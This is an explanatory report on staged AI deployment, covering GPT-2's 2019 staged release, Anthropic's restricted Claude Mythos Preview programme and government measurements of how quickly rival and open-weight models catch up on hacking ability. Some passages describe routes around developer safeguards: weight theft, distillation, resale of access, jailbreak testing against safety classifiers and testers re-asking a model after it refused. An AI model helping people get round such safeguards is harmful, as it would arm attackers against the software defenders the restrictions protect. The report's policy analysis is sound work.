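# Industry-wide coordination to make staged AI deployment effective

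## What staged deployment is and how other developers can cancel it

Staged deployment is the practice of releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model in steps, to more users or with more functions each time, and checking for harm before each step. The early users might be a few security firms, a university laboratory or a limited number of paying customers. If the developer learns from them that the model helps people write convincing phishing emails, it can add protections or postpone the next step while few people have access. Staged deployment can also give defenders a capability before attackers have it. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of organisations in 2026 partly for that reason.

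Staged deployment works only while the capability stays scarce. Once a second developer offers the same capability to everyone without limits, the head start ends and the first developer's caution protects almost nobody. Since 2019, companies and governments have tried to prevent this with pledges, information sharing, testing rules, laws and export controls.

### Hosted models, open weights and safeguards

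The AI models discussed here consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training a model costs much more than adapting it later. Researchers at the software company Salesforce estimated in 2019 that training the language model GPT-2 cost about $250,000, while adapting BERT, a Google model from the same period, to a new task cost about $3. A developer that publishes its model's weights therefore spares others the expense of training it.

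With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's own servers, and users send text and receive answers through a website or programming interface. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 this way in 2020. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's 2022 Oxford thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, explains that hosting let OpenAI vet companies that wanted to build on the model, scan inputs and outputs, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. OpenAI found, for example, that users of one storytelling application were producing sexually explicit stories about children.

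An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can withdraw it, because the copies are on other people's machines. Open weights also have real advantages, including privacy, local control and independence from a supplier. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of release policy, describes a case from July 2026 in which Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems. The commercial hosted models it tried refused to analyse the attack data, so its staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines.

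Those refusals are one of the safeguards developers use to prevent misuse of a model, along with filters, monitoring and account bans. The developer controls these safeguards on a hosted model, although users may find ways around them. If the model is open-weight, a skilled user can remove them. Commey still sees some value in safeguards on open-weight models, since they can deter casual misusers who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

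A developer can use capability thresholds to decide which models need this care. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards, delay or stop. Companies publish their thresholds in policies called safety frameworks. Anthropic's framework requires stronger evaluations, safeguards and security for a model that crosses a threshold. Commey objects that a threshold is an incomplete rule because two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if substitutes for one of them are already easy to get.

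### GPT-2, the first staged release

OpenAI had no such threshold when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could continue a short prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. OpenAI made four versions of different sizes. It published a paper and the smallest version, and withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code.

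OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave misuse as the reason, citing misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing. Staff told Shevlane they had two further motives. They wanted to set a precedent for caution before more dangerous models existed. They had also read a January 2019 post in which Google researchers described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting application, and concluded that they had to act first if they were to act at all.

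Their sense of the danger came largely from playing with the model. One of them had used it to write fake news about Brexit. Many outside researchers were unconvinced. One pointed out that GPT-2 beat the previous best score on a standard measure of word prediction by only 0.8 points. Shevlane treats this as a general difficulty with staging, because AI research moves in small increments and it is hard to say which one is dangerous.

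The release then went in four steps:

- 14 February 2019: the version with 124 million parameters.
- May 2019: 355 million parameters. OpenAI reasoned that many others could already train a model of this strength.
- August 2019: 774 million parameters, together with a model contract for sharing unreleased systems with researchers.
- 5 November 2019: the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 264 days after the announcement.

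Between steps, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with four universities and research centres that studied the larger versions. According to OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the contract required each partner to report every four weeks and submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

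Some of this research directly influenced OpenAI's final release decision. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model, since it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, which was already public.

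### The copies

OpenAI acknowledged in February that other researchers could reproduce its work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible."

Several developers did hold back. Hugging Face, then a maker of chatbots, trained its own version and said it would release nothing bigger until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues, although it thought they overestimated the risk. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and withheld the weights, but it published the code, which made it easier for anyone with enough hardware to train a copy. A team from the University of Washington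 and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. The team withheld the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email.

The case of Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, shows how much depended on persuasion. In June 2019 he announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had worked on the project for roughly 200 hours and used computing that he valued at $43,000, which Google had given him for free. OpenAI's head of policy called him and explained the risks of disinformation, but Leahy still leaned towards release. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, argued that GPT-2 would do little harm but that a habit of respecting another laboratory's caution could matter a great deal later.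 Leahy decided not to publish his copy, which turned out to be much weaker than the original.

Nobody had that conversation with Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University. They had emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice and received no reply. On 22 August 2019 they publicly released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of the model, partly to show that an attacker could do the same. They also had free computing from Google, worth about $500,000 by their first estimate. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted and that a patient person could have made the copy for under $10,000. Gokaslan thought Google provided the computing because projects like these advertised its specialised chips.

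In September Salesforce published a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose output was easier to steer than GPT-2's. The Grover team then released its largest model on the grounds that similar ones were already public. Each release gave developers who were still withholding their models less reason to do so.

OpenAI kept to its plan and published the full model on 5 November, although larger models were already available. It said it wanted to give the field a complete test case. A senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision. The public had lacked access to the full-size capability for at most 189 of the 264 days.

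OpenAI concluded that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that motivated actors could copy a language model without any release. Its best detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which it judged too low to rely on alone. The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that staging worked. A comparable model had been freely available for 75 days before the last stage of GPT-2's release, also without visible harm, so GPT-2 may have been less dangerous than OpenAI feared. The monitoring also covered mainly public forums, where the most capable attackers are least likely to appear.

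Solaiman and colleagues drew three recommendations from the year: frameworks for weighing the harms and benefits of publication, better ways for outsiders to study unreleased models, and communication channels between AI organisations. They had experienced the lack of communication most directly. OpenAI could find out little about other groups' progress in copying its model, and before February it had not known whether or when anyone else would publish a similar system.

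### Whether a norm took hold

Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success". He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded something close to the full GPT-2. He also found that the large companies had become somewhat more cautious. Google withheld a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot in January 2020, and Microsoft withheld the weights of a 17-billion-parameter model soon afterwards. Companies can withhold models because they review papers before publication, employ policy staff and lawyers, and worry about bad press. But they acted quietly, and Shevlane could not interview the researchers involved. Part of his evidence about their motives therefore comes from OpenAI staff, who had an interest in believing that others had followed their example.

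Universities were harder to coordinate, because no one had the authority to order academics to delay publication and their careers depended on publishing. At one leading conference in 2020, nearly 500 organisations contributed more than 1,000 papers, and over half of the papers had only academic authors. Shevlane concluded that too many people could reproduce GPT-2 for OpenAI to coordinate them.

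OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3, which it offered only through hosted access. The model had 175 billion parameters and took more than 100 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. That expense reduced the number of developers who could copy it, and in February 2022, about two years after its training, no open equivalent had appeared. An employee described hosting to Shevlane as "unfinished business from GPT-2". From then on, staging mostly meant opening one hosted model to more people and more uses, whereas in 2019 it had meant publishing progressively larger versions. Staging a hosted model can still work when rivals have equally strong models, as long as they also control misuse. It fails if another developer releases an open-weight copy or sells access without monitoring.

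The custom of waiting to release open weights did not last. Commey compares GPT-2, whose full weights came out 264 days after its announcement, with four later models. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were downloadable on the day they were announced, and Kimi K3 was downloadable within eleven days. Two of the four developers, DeepSeek and the maker of Kimi K3, are Chinese, and OpenAI invented staged release. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, and a same-day release does not imply carelessness, since OpenAI tried to train gpt-oss to misbehave before publishing its weights.

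### How a withheld capability reaches other people

Copying from published research, as happened in 2019, is one of several methods of getting around a developer's restrictions. An agreement among developers would affect each of these methods differently.

Independent development means that another team trains an equivalent model. Members of an agreement can promise to stage the models they build, but they can't bind a team that never joined. Any delay can last no longer than the capability lag, which is the time until another model performs as well as the leading closed one.

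Theft and leaks give other people the original weights. A leak may come from the developer or a trusted early user, and Solaiman and colleagues noted that each added partner raises the risk. Developers could agree on common security standards, which would make theft harder but not impossible.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can copy much of the stronger model's ability at lower cost. Developers do this openly with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, published six smaller distilled models alongside R1. A rival can also try to distill any hosted model that it can query often enough. Companies could help counter this by warning each other about suspicious accounts and patterns of use, though warnings would not help with outputs the rival has already collected.

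A reseller buys access to a hosted model and sells it to customers the developer would have refused. Shared checks on customers would help, because a reseller banned by one company can otherwise move to the next.

An open-weight release by a rival, at home or abroad, cancels staged deployment most broadly. It gives everyone immediate and permanent access, including people who could never have stolen or distilled a model. An agreement prevents such a release only if the rival has signed it and keeps its word. Developers can therefore use an agreement to completely prevent only releases by its members. They can reduce theft, distillation and resale, but they can't stop outsiders from training and publishing their own models.

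Commey's model makes it possible to see what partial closure is worth. Suppose each route $j$ has a constant rate $\lambda_j$ per year of delivering an adequate substitute to an attacker, independently of the others. The attacker uses whichever arrives first, so the rates add up and the expected wait is

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Commey's baseline for sophisticated attackers is a total rate of 0.95 per year, or a wait of about 1.05 years. An agreement that cut that rate by a tenth would lengthen the wait to 1.17 years, and one that cut it by half would double the wait to 2.1 years. The baseline is illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates. The model also treats different actors' waits as independent, which fits theft better than an open-weight release that reaches every attacker on the same day.

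The same model also supports an argument against withholding. Restriction delays only those who have no other way to get the capability. A state agency may steal or distil a model, while a small hospital can do neither. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction leaves attackers with the capability for longer than defenders. Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything, since open release also equips opportunists who would otherwise have had nothing, and no one can undo it.

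### The collective problem and three tests

A developer that waits gives up sales, users and scientific credit while it does so. OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for some months, and a senior employee told Shevlane that it was a strain to know another laboratory might publish first. Hosting a model involves little sacrifice because it brings in revenue, but keeping the number of customers small involves much more. The developer bears these losses alone, while the benefit of waiting goes mostly to the public and can be removed by any one rival.

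Staged deployment is harder to sustain when more developers can release the same capability. If six groups could each release it, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all six would do so is $0.9^6$, or about 53 per cent. With twenty groups it falls to 12 per cent. In practice, developers respond to one another's decisions, which can make restraint more or less likely. Hugging Face waited because OpenAI was waiting, while the Grover team released because others had released. A developer that expects a rival to publish next month has little reason to forgo a month's income when waiting would delay the capability's release by only that month.

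A scheme to protect staged deployment therefore has to reach the developers most likely to break ranks. Three tests show whether it does, and GPT-2 failed all of them:

1. Does the scheme bind non-participants, the developers that never agreed to it? OpenAI could only ask. Leahy listened, and the Brown students and Salesforce published without consulting its policy team.
2. Does it cover open-weight releases? A rule about monitoring users has no purchase on a model that runs on the user's own computer. In 2019 the copies that mattered were all downloadable, and OpenAI had no means of recalling them.
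3. Does it reach foreign developers? A national law can bind every company in the country and still leave the same capability one download away. AI21 in Israel and Leahy in Germany both held back, but they did so by choice, and no authority in the United States could have required it of them.

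## Claude Mythos Preview, released to a few while rivals caught up

Seven years after GPT-2, Anthropic withheld a model whose dangers were much easier to demonstrate than GPT-2's. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. It was concerned about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use, and at writing exploits, the code that uses them.

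Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. They could use it to search their own systems and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

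By then the model had found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

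The model was also far better than its predecessors at turning flaws into attacks. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a test on the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times.

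Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Its hacking skill came from general improvements that every other leading laboratory was also pursuing, as Platformer pointed out in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic therefore expected others to reach the same level soon and wanted the most important software repaired first.

### Finding flaws was faster than fixing them

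Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

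The total of 10,000 is hard to check, because Anthropic did not explain how the partners had rated severity. It gave much more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

- Mythos Preview reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
- Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real (91 per cent) and 1,094 to be high or critical (62 per cent).
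- Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to the people who maintain the software.
- The maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14 per cent.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 1,596 flaws of all severities had been reported to maintainers and 97 had been fixed.

Timing explained some of the shortfall. Security researchers conventionally give maintainers 90 days before making a flaw public, and much of that period remained. Anthropic also missed some patches that maintainers had issued without a public notice. But it acknowledged that there were too few people to reproduce each flaw, confirm its severity, write a report and design a repair. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had yet to report another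 827 confirmed flaws.

Companies repairing their own code moved faster. Users of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. A head start therefore most helps organisations with the staff to act on what they find. Volunteer-run projects gained less, although much of the internet depends on their code. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

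### How soon other models reached the same level

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, measured Mythos Preview with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. The narrow tasks each test particular skills, such as working out what a program does without its source code. The cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step takeover of a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, involves industrial equipment.

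In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

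OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public around 23 April, little more than two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. AISI had soon tested it too, along with a later version of Mythos Preview, and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | none |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | none |
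| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI's first figure for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones was 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The narrow tasks had become too easy to distinguish GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest, each of which would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

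GPT-5.5 had therefore matched a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one the Glasswing partners were using. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the gap in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by combining about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure exploit writing. The version that partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90 per cent range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range 1 to 5). These estimates put the public model roughly four months of ordinary progress behind the restricted one, although the ranges overlap. AISI's ten runs per model are too few to settle the question on their own.

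By August, the level AISI had first measured was no longer rare. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. The best of them did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, matching or slightly exceeding the later version of Mythos Preview. The study does not name the four models, and some may be Anthropic's own, so the figure does not show that four companies had caught up. The testers had also switched off safeguards that ordinary users of the American models would face.

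OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not cross a new threshold in hacking ability. Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack, found in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered. Hacking ability rose more sharply with GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Irregular judged that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though the model did not break into fully hardened ones.

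Anthropic made its own forecast on 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, meaning between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had already come close when Anthropic wrote this. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had told Platformer in April that open-weight models would match the leading models at finding bugs in about six months. That is within the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI later measured for open-weight models' general cyber skill, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

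### OpenAI restricted uses of its model instead

OpenAI also limited access to its models' hacking skills. In April, while Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview to a few organisations, OpenAI offered thousands of developers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an earlier model adapted for defenders, as Neowin reported. On 7 May, OpenAI set out three levels of access in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

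OpenAI illustrates the levels with a user who asks for an exploit for a published flaw to check that a repair works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that looks for vulnerable versions of the software. A user whom OpenAI has vetted for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme receives working exploit code and a vulnerable test server to try it on. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, will run the exploit against a live target. Even at this level, OpenAI blocks requests to steal passwords or write malware. From 1 June it also required individuals with the most permissive access to use stronger login protection.

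GPT-5.5-Cyber was trained mainly to refuse less, and OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

The public could therefore already use the underlying model, with restrictions on particular requests. Anthropic had withheld its whole model, including the ability to write ordinary software or analyse documents.

Google was a launch partner in Glasswing, which meant using a competitor's model to examine its own software. It also hosted Mythos Preview on its cloud service for other participants. Anthropic's announcement includes no commitment from Google or any other partner about how they would release their own models, so Google's membership is not evidence that it had agreed to restrict its own releases.

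Nothing suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated their restrictions. OpenAI was not a Glasswing partner, and Willison wrote on launch day that he would like to see it join. OpenAI said its approach came from conversations with federal and state security officials and with major companies. Imitation is harder to rule out, since OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in the same month as Glasswing. But the terms differ so much that the two companies more likely made separate judgements under similar pressures.

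The US government soon became one of those pressures. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in the summer, only users approved by the White House could try it, according to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. OpenAI's own assessment also gave reason for caution. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, treated all three models in the family, including the smallest, as having high capability in cybersecurity.

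### Wider access and the release of Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools eventually. It also said it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and knew of no other developer that had.

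One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, saying the safeguards were now robust enough. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request and send those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. They also divert suspected attempts at distillation. Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious, and they intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Glasswing partners received the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity restrictions.

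The model still had cyber capabilities behind its classifiers, although Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as lacking them. Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test, which leaves some doubt about how long the classifiers would withstand determined attackers.

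Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic went from treating the model as too disruptive to release to selling a public version. The change took 63 days, less than the 90 days maintainers usually get to repair a flaw. A maintainer who received a report on the day of the April announcement could still have been working on it when Fable 5 appeared. From 9 June onwards, the partners' head start in hacking depended on the classifiers, because the model itself was widely available.

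A US government directive interrupted access to both models later in June, and Anthropic then restored it. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. By then its system looked much like OpenAI's, with a public model that restricted dangerous requests and looser limits for vetted users. Anthropic had already promised a verification programme in April, so it was not necessarily copying OpenAI either.

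### Was it marketing, and did it favour large firms?

Willison noted on the day of the announcement that declaring a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity, though he thought the caution justified. Platformer's author, who disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, sought outside opinions because of similar suspicions about publicity. Stamos told him that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary."

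Sceptics could point to GPT-5.5, which had comparable scores on several tests and caused no catastrophe when it went on sale, but it was a weaker model released with safeguards in place. They could also cite the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for leading AI developers, which argued that the newest models continued a long trend. In early 2025 researchers had forecast a score of 87 per cent on a difficult programming test by early 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93 per cent. But that test measures ordinary software engineering, and the large jump Epoch AI found was in exploit writing.

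The evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142 per cent more high and critical vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. Anthropic's free credits may explain much of this, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed the tools he already had. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which still saves defenders a great deal of work.

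The complaint about large firms is stronger. Most of the named launch partners were very large companies, and some, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Early access could help them compete with smaller firms as well as defend against hackers. Platformer quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who raised the broader concern that a private company now had the power that comes with holding exploits for almost every well-known software project.

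Anthropic answered that repairing widely used software protects everyone who relies on it. It estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Rationing access this way is sensible, and the donations and the scan of open-source projects helped some non-partners. This approach does less for a hospital or small company that runs its own specialised software, because no large supplier will find its flaws.

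### Restraint without an agreement

Anthropic invited other AI companies to help set standards and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. No developer had to promise anything in return, so OpenAI broke no commitment when it released a similar model within weeks.

The release of GPT-5.5 undermined staged deployment less than the copies of GPT-2 had, because OpenAI hosted the model and kept control over its use. But OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how much control was enough. On 22 May, about a month after GPT-5.5 went on general sale, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. The gap in ability between the models may justify some of the difference, but nobody had the authority to decide whether OpenAI was too permissive or Anthropic too cautious. Without a common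 standard, the public's exposure depended on the more permissive company. The same was true of vetting, since an organisation that Anthropic turned away could apply to OpenAI.

This informal restraint was easier because few companies were involved. In spring 2026 the two developers whose models stood out in AISI's tests were both American, sold hosted access and were talking to the US government. Glasswing gave defenders some time to prepare for an open-weight release by someone else, but Anthropic could not delay one.

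## How much protection a head start can buy

The Glasswing partners' head start could last only until someone published an open-weight model of similar skill. In July 2026 AISI measured how long that usually takes by testing two open-weight models that were candidates for the best at hacking and finding the capability lag between each one and the older closed model it matched.

### A lag of four to seven months

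The two models were GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 narrow tasks, the ones in its 96-task set that allowed comparison with older models. The tasks covered skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 someone with one to three years' experience, 19 someone with three to ten, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, and in each attempt it could process up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

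GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far overall as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when new. So the range of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2, but V4-Pro was further behind on this attack.

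Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests. AISI has not published the results for individual models, as Commey notes, so outsiders cannot check how much of the narrowing comes from the choice of models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, had already put the gap in general ability at 4 to 8 months, using other organisations' data.

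The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro, and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so its actual costs may have differed. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who asked again when V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

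AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. It gave the simulated attacks less weight than the narrow tasks because it has only a few networks on which to run them. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The study covers only hacking, so it does not estimate the lag for biology or any other dangerous ability.

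The biggest uncertainty is whether the lag applies to Mythos Preview. The open-weight models had matched closed models from February 2026 and earlier, before the large jumps that April, and AISI warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps. If the same lag held, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that appeared in July, was still significantly behind the newest closed models when UK AISI and CAISI tested it.

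### The race between repair and substitution

A lag of a few months helps only if defenders can finish their repairs within it. Commey turns this into a formula. The chosen defenders receive the model on day one, and the head start succeeds if they finish deploying protection before adversaries obtain an adequate substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Let $m$ be the rate per year at which defenders finish, $s$ the rate at which adversaries obtain a substitute, and $T$ the number of years until public release. The chance that defenders are first is

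$$P = \frac{m}{m+s}\left(1 - e^{-(m+s)T}\right).$$

The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the developer never released the model publicly. It is one half when the two sides are equally fast. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before public release. If $T$ is short, probably neither side has finished by then, and defenders are still unprotected when the model is released. The formula comes from multiplying the probability density of defenders finishing at time $t$, $me^{-mt}$, by the chance that adversaries have not finished by then, $e^{-st}$, and integrating from 0 to $T$.

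Commey's baseline for $m$ is 2.5 a year, so defenders need 4.8 months on average. Suppose the developer waits one year before public release. If adversaries need 5.5 months on average, the middle of AISI's range, then $s$ is about 2.18 and the defenders' chance is 0.53. If developers jointly tighten security, block distillation and hold back open weights, and this lengthens the adversaries' average to 18 months, then $s$ falls to 0.67 and the defenders' chance rises by 23 percentage points to 0.76.

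The gain depends heavily on how long the developer itself waits:

| Time until public release | Chance if adversaries need 5.5 months on average | Chance if they need 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 6 months | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 12 months | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| No public release | 0.53 | 0.79 |

If a developer releases its model to the public after two months, slower rivals add almost no protection, because the developer's own release ends the head start. Anthropic waited about that long before selling Fable 5, although classifiers still restricted the public version. If rivals are fast, waiting longer than a year is pointless. Long delays and industry-wide coordination therefore provide much more protection together than separately.

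Faster repair can protect defenders about as much as coordination can. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses 63 days as the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector. If defenders worked that quickly, a one-year window would give them a 73 per cent chance of success against fast adversaries. Slow repair can make a head start nearly useless. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year window then succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, and an unlimited window succeeds at about the same rate.

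None of these values of $s$ is a measurement. AISI's lag is the time between one model's release and another's, while $s$ depends on when a particular adversary can use a good enough substitute. The adversary may manage that sooner by stealing the weights, distilling the model or buying access through a reseller, or later because running a large open-weight model takes hardware and skill. A substitute may also be good enough to find flaws but too weak to carry out a whole intrusion.

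The formula also assumes that adversaries are as likely to succeed in the first week as in the sixth month, which does not fit open-weight releases very well. If the substitute instead arrived after exactly 5.5 or 18 months, the chances in the one-year example would be 0.68 and 0.92. Both are higher than before, but the gain from coordination is almost the same.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence on how defenders used a real head start. It compares large US companies in Project Glasswing with Chinese technology companies that could not obtain the model. The US companies more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the Chinese ones and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4 per cent.

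The share fell because the companies disclosed many more flaws while the number exploited did not change. This is still good news for defenders, since disclosure can tell attackers where to look. But the lower share does not show that users were safer, because Mosk could see when a company issued a fix but not when its customers installed it.

### Defenders outside the chosen group

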